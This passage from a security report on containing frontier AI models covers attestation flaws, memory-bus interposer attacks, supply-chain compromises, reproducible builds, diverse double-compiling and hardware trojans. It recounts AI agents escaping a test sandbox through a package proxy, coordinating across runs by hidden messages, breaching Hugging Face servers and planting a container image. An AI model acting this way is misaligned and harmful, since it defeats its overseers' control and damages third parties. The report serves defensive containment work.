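| Tamper protection for computing cores and memory | Data are unencrypted there during computation | Vendors exclude physical attacks |
| Only signed code, including the small programs for individual operations | An intruder on the host cannot run a program of their own on the weights | NVIDIA signs the firmware; Blackwell's code verification relies on the host processor |

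Dependence on the host is the most serious gap for containment. If a model's code breaks out and takes over the host, an accelerator that can reject the host's requests still protects the weights, but one that relies on the host processor does so only if that processor's protection also holds. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

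NVIDIA has since introduced the Rubin generation. Its main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 accelerators and 36 Vera processors. NVIDIA lists the rack as in full production and claims in a technical overview that it provides the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. Unlike its predecessor, Grace, the Vera processor supports confidential computing. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection among its processors and accelerators.

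If the encryption works as described, Rubin meets the draft's requirement for protected links within a rack. It also lets a buyer get the processor and the accelerator from one company, which reduces the number of vendors to trust but makes that company's mistakes more damaging. However, a protected area that spans both kinds of chip doesn't by itself let the accelerator defend itself against its host, and encrypted links don't protect the computing cores from someone who opens the chip. Buyers would need separate answers from NVIDIA on both points.

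### Permitted operations that leak data in combination

Signing every program is not enough to keep the weights secret, because an intruder on the host may misuse programs that are already signed. An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or copying a result. In a composition attack, someone combines permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal by itself. For example, a model might need one operation that works on the weights and another that exports a finished answer. If the host controls the order of operations, an intruder there might use the second to export an intermediate result that contains the weights.

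Checking every combination is impractical, because 100 permitted operations can form 100^5, or 10 billion, sequences of five. Thiergart and colleagues write that current products have no mechanism against such attacks, and they name two possible remedies.

One option is to have the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also removes the host processor from the trusted computing base. The other is to merge many operations into larger programs, called fused kernels (unrelated to operating-system kernels), and verify that these programs leak nothing, alone or in combination. Developers could do this without the chip maker's help, but the software would be harder to write.

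Both remedies suit a finished model that repeats the same calculation for every answer. They suit research less well, because researchers often change the calculation, and each change would need a new approval or a new fused kernel. The draft leaves open whether the remedies are feasible for training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals. Neither remedy restricts what the model writes in its permitted output.

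### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, three sets of results showed how much the security of trusted execution environments depends on preventing physical access to the hardware. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory modules.

The attacks exploit a trade-off in how servers encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted text, as long as the key stays the same. An observer who sees encrypted text reappear at an address therefore knows that the data there have returned to an earlier value, and enough such matches can reveal a secret. Intel's older SGX design for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer design raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte but gave up protection against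 altered or replayed data.

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities, used an interposer that cost less than €50. The interposer misdirects memory requests so that an attacker can reach protected memory. The same team had broken AMD's protection with BadRAM in 2024, and *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a TU Graz talk abstract, notes that Battering RAM also defeats the firmware defences that vendors added in response. WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that its interposer cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts.

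TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended WireTap to DDR5, the newer type of server memory. They also needed control of the host's operating system to route the protected program's data where they could see it.

| Attack | Interposer cost | Systems | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, including the ability to change it on Intel SGX |
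| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD |

Earlier attackers seemed to need far more money. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone tapping the memory connection could learn which addresses a protected program used. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, at least 170 times what they spent on their own.

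Stealing an attestation key does more damage than stealing one program's data. TEE.fail showed that a key from a fully updated Intel machine could sign false statements for software running with no protection. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's check while running AI workloads unprotected, by presenting an attestation from an NVIDIA accelerator in a different computer as their own. This required a false statement about the host but no key from the accelerator, which supports the SL5 draft's objection to accelerators that depend on a host.

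The vendors replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel said that its memory encryption gives only limited secrecy against a physical attacker, and that it did not plan to assign Battering RAM or WireTap a number in the public vulnerability list. It recommended an integrity mode on its newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's later announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), leaves its position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise calls physical attacks out of scope, and AMD plans no mitigation.

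This position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but less so for a facility that has to withstand attacks by a state. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible ways to reach a server, and says the attack would leave no trace. A contained model can't install a circuit board, so the attack needs a person with physical access, such as a technician or somebody who handles the server before delivery.

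Existing processors will probably remain exposed. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption with a microcode update, a kind of patch for processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes, partly because performance was one reason the more secure SGX design disappeared. Operators can reduce the damage by accepting attestations only from particular processors they know are in a guarded place. In the hypothetical building, the verifier would recognise the 1,250 servers the operators installed and reject a key stolen from a machine elsewhere. A key stolen inside the building would still work until somebody noticed the theft.

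### Attacks that need only software

Guards cannot stop an attack carried out by software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) reported a chain of flaws in AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that lets software extract a secret seed from the chip. The processor derives a different attestation key from this seed for each firmware version, so that a machine running old firmware cannot pass as an updated one. Anyone with the seed can derive the key for any version. The result concerns one older generation of processors, but it matters more for containment than a cheaper interposer would, because a model that took over the right parts of such a machine might be able to forge the evidence that the machine was secure.

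Software can also cause memory faults in accelerators. Memory cells sit so close together that intensive use of one row can change bits in neighbouring rows. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed in *GPUHammer* that a program could do this on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. By changing a single bit, they cut the accuracy of another user's image-recognition model on the same card from about 80 percent to under 1 percent. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which can repair isolated faults but somewhat reduces speed and capacity.

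The A6000 uses a different kind of memory from the accelerators that train frontier models, so the result does not transfer directly. The experiment damaged a model but did not steal its weights or break out of the machine. However, it needed only permission to run a program on the accelerator, which a model that does AI research would have. Operators can run the research model's experiments on separate accelerators, so that a fault affects only those experiments.

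### Tamper-resistant enclosures

Some of the most detailed proposals for resisting physical attack come from work on verifying agreements about AI. In a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are meant to let a developer prove to others, such as the parties to a treaty, how it has used its accelerators, without revealing its research. A "guarantee processor" would monitor each accelerator and check that its use follows agreed rules. A "secure enclosure" would protect the equipment from tampering by anyone, including its owner.

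The enclosure could be tamper-evident, meaning that opening it leaves signs an inspector can find. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough to verify past use, because nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. A guarantee about future use requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the accelerator before an intruder can steal its keys or get around the rules. The SL5 draft also allows for a response to tampering, such as erasing sensitive data, but leaves the mechanism to the developer.

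The operators of a containment facility own their hardware and can inspect it often, but they need more than evidence of tampering, because an intruder who copies a key can use it before the next inspection. Erasing the keys as soon as tampering is detected would prevent that, and would usually do less harm than destroying the accelerator. The enclosure would also have to cover the host processor and its memory. An enclosure around the accelerator alone would not have stopped TEE.fail, which used an interposer between the two.

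False alarms become expensive at this scale. If each of 10,000 enclosures had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of triggering by mistake, the building would lose about ten accelerators a year, or more if one alarm disabled a whole server. The enclosure must also let out heat and allow for repairs. Petrie and Aarne's design goals therefore include rare false positives, compatibility with cooling systems and little effect on reliability. They suggest an added cost of 1 to 2 percent might be acceptable in typical cases, and about 5 percent if regulations required it.

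Building the protection into new accelerators would make it harder to remove, but such designs would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier development. That is 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to fall out of use. Adding a separate device to existing accelerators would be faster, and a modified network card could serve as the guarantee processor. However, an attacker could detach such a device more easily, so it depends more on the enclosure around it.

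### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows that a recognised key was used to sign a statement about firmware and software. The results on Intel and AMD processors show that the signer may not be the chip that was supposed to hold the key. Even when the key is safe, a signed driver with an exploitable flaw or a signed hypervisor with a mistake in its permissions still passes every check.

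Attestation cannot show that a chip is free of tampering, because the chip itself takes the measurements and signs them. A hardware trojan could leave the firmware untouched, so all the hashes would match. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that someone who changes a chip during manufacture can bypass every other security mechanism. They require developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that memory isolation works, attestations are valid and the chip rejects unsigned firmware, but a chip with a dormant trojan could pass all three.

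Attestation is strong evidence that firmware has not been swapped or altered, but it is almost no evidence that the chip itself can be trusted. If someone had altered the design shared by all the accelerators in a building, the operators could receive 10,000 valid attestations from compromised chips. Operators therefore have to base their trust in the chips on how they were manufactured, or use verification methods that don't require a trusted accelerator.

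## Controlling the software supply chain

Attestation can confirm that a server loaded the approved software, but an AI system may still be able to escape through that software. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment through a service that supplied them with software packages (ready-made code that programmers add to their own programs). The agents then broke into Hugging Face.

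### The package service in OpenAI's test environment

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each agent worked in a container. Many agents needed to install packages, but OpenAI did not want the containers to contact public package sites directly. It therefore ran its own installation of JFrog's Artifactory, software that fetches packages from outside and keeps copies for internal users.

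Many companies do the same, because it leaves fewer connections to guard. But Artifactory accepted requests from the agents and was also connected to the internet. Any flaw that let an agent control Artifactory's outgoing requests would let that agent reach the internet, and the agents found more than one. The agents also shared a credential that let them both read and write files on Artifactory. They used this access to leave one another messages, so agents in test runs that should have been separate began to cooperate.

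On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's direct network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories while looking for answers to the test. Most of their 17,600 actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The whole chain of events used 3 million GPU hours, according to *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (JFrog, 2026). The hypothetical building's 10,000 accelerators would supply that in 12.5 days.

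OpenAI had several warnings:

- On 26 May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the messages and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
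- On 4 July, heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, removed the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and told JFrog.

The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI had taken two days to deal with the flaw it knew about, but the complex product that still separated the agents from the internet had other flaws. OpenAI detected the new activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

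The agents also attacked the supply chain inside OpenAI. They replaced Artifactory's copy of a trusted container image (a file with everything a container needs to start) with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the substitute, but malicious code planted in a shared package store can reach the many machines that rely on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

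OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment. It now requires a small virtual machine around all high-risk or untrusted code that models run, with separate network controls at the sandbox and in the wider cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can reach, and regularly tests the boundary with automated tools.

A containment facility could go further and keep its approved packages in a read-only store with no outside connection. Staff would fill the store over a one-way link. An agent that took over the store could still attack its other users, but it would have no path from there to the internet. This would be somewhat less convenient for researchers, who could no longer get a new package seconds after requesting it.

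### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

People had attacked software suppliers long before AI agents did. In 2020, hackers broke into SolarWinds, whose software many governments and companies use, and put malicious code into an update. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that the update gave them access to thousands of networks. The hackers had tampered with the system that compiled the product, so the malicious code did not appear in the company's stored source code. SolarWinds then signed the compiled update, so customers who checked the signature found it valid.

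The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools in most Linux systems, took advantage of trust between volunteers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping the project and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024, this person released a version with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor gave remote access to anyone with a secret key. The contributor hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data, and included the script that activated it in the release archive but not in the public source repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second too long. By then, it had reached only test versions of the major Linux distributions.

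### Package registries in 2025 and 2026

Programmers get most packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A registry checks that whoever uploads a new version has the publisher's credentials, so an attacker who steals them can pass the check. Shai-Hulud, a worm that first spread through npm in September 2025, stole publishing credentials from infected machines and used them to infect more packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a worm compromised more than 400 npm packages in August 2026.

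A stronger check is a signed record of where a package came from. Under the SLSA framework, the build system signs a statement of which source code and process produced the package. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of web-development tools, in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). All of them had valid SLSA records because the attackers had got their code into TanStack's own release system. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid SLSA records.

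Attackers also got past an approval rule at LiteLLM, a tool that lets programs use many AI models through one interface. After an earlier attack in March 2026, the company had begun signing its container images and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. On 21 October, attackers published a malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when the company accidentally published a file containing a master key to one of its internal tools. Staff noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key.

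The attackers used that key to obtain credentials for three engineers' accounts. They redirected the release process to their own repository, whose name, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), differed from the real one by a single hyphen. They used one engineer's account to start the release and another's to approve it. That week, the company had temporarily let any two engineers approve releases so that it could deliver bug fixes faster. The rule checked only that two accounts had agreed, so the attackers could satisfy it by controlling both. A containment facility that requires two people to approve critical operations needs to confirm that two people are actually there.

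*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that users downloaded the malicious package about 49,000 times in roughly two hours.

Some malicious packages also pass tests. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two credential-stealing versions of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents. The toolkit still worked normally, so it would have passed a test of its functions. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) notes that the attacker uploaded the second version after PyPI had already quarantined the first.

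Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes packages designed to pass sandbox testing. Their malicious code was encrypted, and the key was the name of another piece of software that a real project would usually have loaded. A sandbox that loaded the package by itself lacked the key, so it did not detect the malicious code.

Attackers can also compromise containment tools. Tensorlake sells a service that runs AI agents and their code in isolation. In October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the package its customers use to connect to the service. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the malicious code ran when developers installed the package on their own machines, outside the sandbox.

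### A procedure for outside software

No single check would have stopped all of these attacks, so operators need several. The table lists them in the order operators would apply them to a new package.

| Step | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory: list every package, including those that other packages need | Forgotten software and reported flaws | Problems that nobody has reported |
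| Removal of unneeded packages | Every flaw and backdoor in the removed code | Problems in the code that remains |
| Pinned local copies: store exact versions, identified by their hashes | Malicious releases that appear later | A version that was already malicious when the operators copied it |
| Review by people and scanners | Known malware and clumsy changes | Well-disguised code |
| Isolated builds: compile on a clean machine with no network | Hidden downloads, theft of credentials, leftovers from earlier builds | Malicious source code or a corrupted compiler |
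| Reproducible builds: compare files from independent builders | Tampering on one build machine | Malicious source code, or a corrupted compiler that all the builders use |
| Signing with public logs | Files altered after signing, and signatures made in secret | Malicious files from the publisher's own release system |
| Staged updates: install on a few servers first | Crashes and obvious misbehaviour | Code that waits for a date or a trigger |

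Many organisations have trouble with the inventory. In Plexal and GCSCC's survey of just 18 people, 78 percent (about 14) said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain.

Removing packages lowers the risk of compromise without requiring anyone to detect malware. Suppose a system uses 500 packages and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. With 100 packages, it falls to about 10 percent.

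Pinning would have protected many LiteLLM users. Container images have labels such as "latest", and for about two and a half hours this label pointed to the malicious build. Anyone who requested the "latest" image during that time got the malicious build, unless they had pinned their request to an earlier image by its hash.

Reviewers should compare a release with the public source code, because the script that activated the XZ backdoor appeared only in the release. But it can be hard to tell which source code a release came from. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes this kind of checking, summarises a study of 2,984 popular Python packages. For about 15 percent of them, the usual method of looking up the version number failed, which left auditors with more than 10 million source changes to search. A method based on the files' contents reduced this to under 65,000.

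Isolated builds also limit what malicious code can steal. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that operators should delete build environments after each job, use credentials that expire within an hour and block connections to any destination not on an approved list. The code that stole credentials from users of Microsoft's toolkit would have found little to steal on such a machine and no permitted destination to send it to.

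A public log is a list of signatures that anyone can read and from which nobody can quietly remove an entry. An attacker who steals a publisher's signing key must either add each signature to the log, where the publisher may notice it, or leave it out, in which case careful users will reject the file. The log helps only if publishers check it for signatures they did not make. Logs commonly arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, so proving that one of n entries is in the log takes about log₂(n) hashes. For 1 billion entries, that is 30 hashes, or less than 1 kilobyte, which staff can carry across an air gap with the file.

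The operators of the hypothetical building might stage an update by first installing it on 12 of their 1,250 servers and running the model's usual work on them for a few days.

### How much software builds reproducibly

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source code, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a compiler writing the current time or a folder name into the file.

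Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, has made the most visible progress. A public service rebuilds its packages and compares them with the ones users download. In May 2026, *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) reported that, for the type of processor in most servers, 97.2 percent of packages matched in the next release and 95.6 percent in the current one. Only 82.7 percent of security updates for the current release matched, although that group is small. Debian now generally blocks new packages that do not build reproducibly and existing ones that no longer do.

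| Software | Share that rebuilds identically |
|---|---|
| Debian, next release | 97.2% |
| Debian, current release | 95.6% |
| Debian, security updates for the current release | 82.7% |
| F-Droid Android apps that once matched | About 78% |
| Popular Python packages | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool |

The last two rows come from studies that Reproducible Builds summarised in July 2026. For F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had once matched. They rebuilt 83 percent, and 94 percent of those still matched. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures, which is a good reason to keep local copies of everything a build needs.

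The Python result matters more for AI, because most AI software is written in Python. The malicious code in LiteLLM was not in the project's official source, so an independent rebuild would have produced a different file. But if more than four in five rebuilds differ anyway, a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. The Python study introduced a tool that ignores harmless differences. The tool showed that the files were equivalent for 60.2 or 78.9 percent of the rebuilds that used equivalent source code. This is a large improvement, but operators then have to trust the tool to ignore only harmless differences.

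Operators can also make reproducibility a condition of installation. In June, Reproducible Builds (2026) described how to set up a Debian system that installs only reproducible packages. Levsen's example, a real system, had 2,268 packages, 60 of which were not reproducible. Operators would have to replace, repair or do without those 60, a manageable number. Levsen, who helps run Debian's rebuilding service, asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him. To avoid relying on that service alone, operators should also run their own or compare several.

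### Thompson's compiler attack

Matching builds show that a program came from its source code only if the compiler has not been corrupted. If every builder uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all produce the same corrupted file. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how this could happen in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The idea came from Karger and Schell's 1974 evaluation of Multics.

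Thompson's corrupted compiler recognised two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a backdoor that accepted a secret password. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it added both tricks to the new compiler. Once he had built this compiler, he could delete the tricks from the source. Anyone who then used it to compile the clean source would get another corrupted compiler.

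An operator could therefore read all the source code, rebuild everything on an isolated machine and still have the backdoor. A mathematical proof that extends to a program's machine code would expose the backdoor in that program. seL4 has such a proof for some configurations, but few other programs do.

### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, developed a test for this attack, which he called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second compiler to check the first. Suppose the operators have the source code S of a compiler and a ready-made executable A, which its supplier says came from using the compiler to compile S. They also have an unrelated compiler, T, that can compile S. The test has three steps:

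1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, A1.
2. Compile S with A1 to get another, A2.
3. Compare A2 with A, byte for byte.

A1 will usually be a different file from A, because T generates machine code differently from the compiler that built A. But if A is a faithful build of S, it does the same job as A1, so the two should produce identical files when they compile the same program. Step 2 compiles S itself, so A2 should be identical to A.

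For example, suppose an honest A is 100 kilobytes and Thompson's trick adds 2 kilobytes. Suppose also that T produces files that are 50% larger from the same source.

| Situation | A | A1 | A2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compilers are honest | 100 KB | 150 KB | 100 KB | A2 matches A |
| Only A has the trick | 102 KB | 150 KB | 100 KB | Mismatch reveals a problem |
| Both have the same trick | 102 KB | 153 KB | 102 KB | A2 matches A, although A is corrupt |

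If only A has the trick, rebuilding A with itself would produce the same 102 kilobytes every time and look normal. The test works because T never adds the trick, so A1 doesn't have it and can't pass it on to A2.

The last row shows the main assumption, that T does not share the backdoor. T can have bugs and even backdoors of its own, as long as it still compiles S correctly. If T has the backdoor and A does not, A2 will be 102 kilobytes and fail to match. The operators would then know that something was wrong, but not which compiler was at fault. They could repeat the test with a third compiler, and an attacker would have to corrupt all the compilers to pass every test.

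An unrelated compiler can be hard to find, because developers often use one compiler to build another. If someone built T with an old version of A, T might have inherited the trick. Operators should look for compilers from different organisations and find out how they were first built. A compiler older than A can be a good choice, since its developers could hardly have planned for A's source code before it existed.

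The method also requires A to produce the same output every time, so it depends on the same work that makes builds reproducible. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation formally proves that the test works under its assumptions. He also tried it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, the main open-source compiler for Linux. The test detected the corrupted Lisp compiler and showed that the GCC executable matched its source code.

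Even if the results match, S itself could still contain a backdoor, which reviewers would have to find. The test also requires access to S. Companies that sell proprietary compilers usually keep the source code secret, so customers have to rely on the company to run the test. Nvidia, for example, keeps the source code secret for parts of the software that compiles programs for its accelerators.

### Building a toolchain from a small seed

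Another way to guard against a corrupted compiler is to avoid using any ready-made compiler. Builders start from a seed, a program small enough for a person to check its machine code by hand. They use it to build a slightly more capable tool, then use that tool to build the next, until they have a modern compiler.

Guix, a Linux distribution, completed such a chain in 2023. Its seed is a 357-byte program that converts hexadecimal digits into machine code. At one minute per byte, a person could check it in under six hours. The next few tools add labels and readable names for instructions, and they lead to a simple compiler for part of the C language. That compiler builds a more complete one, which can build an old version of GCC, which in turn builds newer versions. Guix can build more than 22,000 packages from this seed.

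The seed greatly reduces the amount of machine code that people have to accept without source, but somebody still has to read the source code of every tool in the chain, including old compilers that few people now understand. Guix also used an existing operating-system kernel and a ready-made program to manage the build, and either could interfere with the results. A related project, live-bootstrap, tries to remove both. Neither project can rule out malicious changes to the computer's firmware or processor.

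A compiler from such a chain makes a good second compiler for Wheeler's test. Operators could build it once on an isolated machine, keep it, and use it to check each new version of their normal compiler. This would usually be faster than repeating the whole chain for each version.

### The update dilemma

All these checks take time, and while operators carry them out, the system still has publicly known flaws that the model could exploit. Installing updates quickly avoids this delay but lets in code that nobody has examined.

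Models can already exploit such flaws. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents identified a recently disclosed flaw in their machine's Linux kernel. They found a published attack, adapted it and took over the machine. An air gap would have stopped them from downloading the attack, but a capable model might develop one itself.

JFrog argues that speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. JFrog has an interest in this view, because the flaws were in its product and it repaired them quickly, but later events give the view some support. Another Artifactory flaw became public at the end of August, and on 2 September the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed it among flaws that attackers are using. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) shows that the flaw also affected early releases of version 7.161, which JFrog had recommended in July. An operator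 who waited two weeks before installing each update would have been exposed while attacks were under way. However, speed was not enough at OpenAI, where agents got out again two days after the first repair.

Many companies now wait a few days before installing a new version of a package, hoping somebody else will find any malicious code first. How much this helps depends on the attacker.

| Compromise | Time before discovery or removal | Would a seven-day wait have helped? |
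|---|---|---|
| Tensorlake, 2026 | About 11 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | 34 days | No |
| DevGating packages, 2026 | Up to 68 days, with some still on PyPI | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About nine months | No |

A short wait works well against criminals who steal as many passwords as they can before anyone notices, but it does little against patient states, the attackers an SL5 facility most needs to stop. The quick attacks are also less dangerous behind an air gap, because the malicious code has nowhere to send the passwords. A containment facility therefore gains less from a short wait than an ordinary company does, and it risks more by leaving flaws unpatched.

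Operators can reduce the conflict by prioritizing updates according to what the model can reach. A flaw in the kernel, hypervisor or accelerator driver beneath the model is urgent, while one in office software that the model cannot reach can wait for a full review. For urgent flaws, operators can often turn off the faulty function until they have checked the update. They can also apply only the lines that fix the flaw instead of installing a whole new version. Two people can read a 20-line change carefully in an afternoon, but a new version of the Linux kernel may change hundreds of thousands of lines. For the few components with machine-checked proofs, a small proof checker can confirm that the new version still meets its specification.

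If none of this is possible, the operators can stop the model while they review the update. A public service could rarely do this, but a contained research model has no customers waiting for answers. In the hypothetical building, a three-day stop would lose 720,000 accelerator-hours, so managers would be under pressure to shorten the review or keep the model running.

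## Controlling the hardware supply chain

A malicious circuit stays in a chip for as long as the chip is in use, whereas operators can replace a bad software package in minutes. Operators also can't check an accelerator by rebuilding it from its source and comparing the result, as they can with some programs, because only a few factories can make such a chip and the design files are trade secrets. The security of the hypothetical building therefore depends partly on what many suppliers did before its 1,250 servers arrived.

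### From design to delivery

An accelerator begins as a description in a hardware design language, which looks much like source code. The chip company writes some of it and licenses other parts as ready-made blocks. Design software converts the description into logic gates and then into a layout, a file that gives the exact shape of every layer. The factory or a contractor uses the layout to make masks, the stencils used to project the pattern onto silicon wafers. Other plants package the finished chips, mount them on circuit boards and assemble the servers.

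| Stage | Who could alter the product | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed design blocks | The licensing company's engineers, or intruders in its network | A hidden circuit in every chip that uses the block |
| Design software | The software's maker, or someone who tampers with the chip company's copy | Changes that do not appear in the engineers' own description |
| The chip company's design | A dishonest engineer, or a model that helps with the design | Precise control over a function such as memory isolation |
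| Layout and masks | Anyone who can reach the files on their way to production | Changes made after the designers' last check |
| Factory | Process engineers and other staff | Changes too small for most inspections to find |
| Packaging and testing | Staff at the packaging plant | An extra or substituted chip in the package, or a test that passes bad parts |
| Board and server assembly | The board maker or the assembly plant | An extra component on the wires between the processor, memory and network |
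| Firmware | Anyone who controls the signing key or the update process | Control of a device before the operating system starts |
| Shipping, storage and repair | Carriers, resellers, technicians or an intelligence agency | Altered machines for one chosen buyer |

*The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020) reports that chip manufacturing takes hundreds of steps and that one semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers. Each of the leading sellers of design blocks can have its work in tens of billions of chips a year. A chip company that buys a block usually has no known-good copy to compare it with, so its engineers can only look for unexpected components or outputs. Design software resembles the compiler in Thompson's attack in that few people read its output.

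According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), one person with access to the layout files could change the layout, and the factory would then produce the altered chip by its normal process. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes inserting extra logic at this point as the most versatile threat, though a difficult one for both attackers and defenders.

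A change made early in the supply chain reaches every customer, possibly including the attacker's own government, and any of them might discover it. An attacker who waits until a particular order ships can target only the intended victim, but is usually limited to changes a technician can make to a finished machine, such as installing new firmware or adding a component.

### Triggers and payloads

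A hardware trojan usually has a trigger, which waits for some event, and a payload, which does the damage. The event may be a secret value in the data, a sequence of values or the passage of time. A timed trigger needs only a counter. On a chip running at 1 billion cycles a second, a 40-bit counter runs out after about 18 minutes. Adding 17 bits extends this to about four and a half years, which is longer than any factory test. Switching off the power resets the counter unless the trojan can save the count in permanent memory.

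A timer can trigger a hardware backdoor behind an air gap. So can a secret value, if it reaches the chip in training data or in a document given to the model. The payload most damaging to containment would make a processor ignore its memory permissions, so the proofs of seL4 and xv6 would no longer apply. Another payload might weaken the random numbers a machine uses to make its encryption keys.

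Such changes can be made without adding any transistors or wires. Chip makers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to make transistors work. In 2013, Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni, Christof Paar and Wayne Burleson showed that doping existing transistors differently could fix a logic gate's output at one value. They applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's processors. The output still passed standard tests of randomness, but an attacker who knew of the change would have had far fewer possible keys to try.

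A2, a hardware trojan that Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan presented in 2016, has an analogue trigger. A tiny capacitor gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches, then slowly loses it. In normal use the capacitor never fills. If a program makes the wire switch often enough in a short time, the capacitor fills and changes a bit that gives the program full privileges. The researchers had a processor manufactured with this trojan, and the trojan worked. A contained model could write a program that fires the same kind of trigger, but the model would have to know which wire to use. *T-TER* (2019) proposes a defence against A2: designers lay wires around sensitive connections so that tampering would be evident.

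Both experiments prove that such trojans are possible. Neither is evidence that anyone has put one in a commercial product.

### Why ordinary testing misses trojans

Factories test chips by feeding them inputs and checking the outputs. Levine explains that these tests can reveal a change to a known function but not an added function, because the tester doesn't know which input would activate it. Testers can also measure a chip's timing and power use and compare them with those of a trusted chip. A small trojan changes both very little, and normal manufacturing variation can hide the difference.

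The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) states that accidental defects in data-centre chips escape manufacturing tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. These tests should be even less likely to catch a deliberate alteration designed to evade them.
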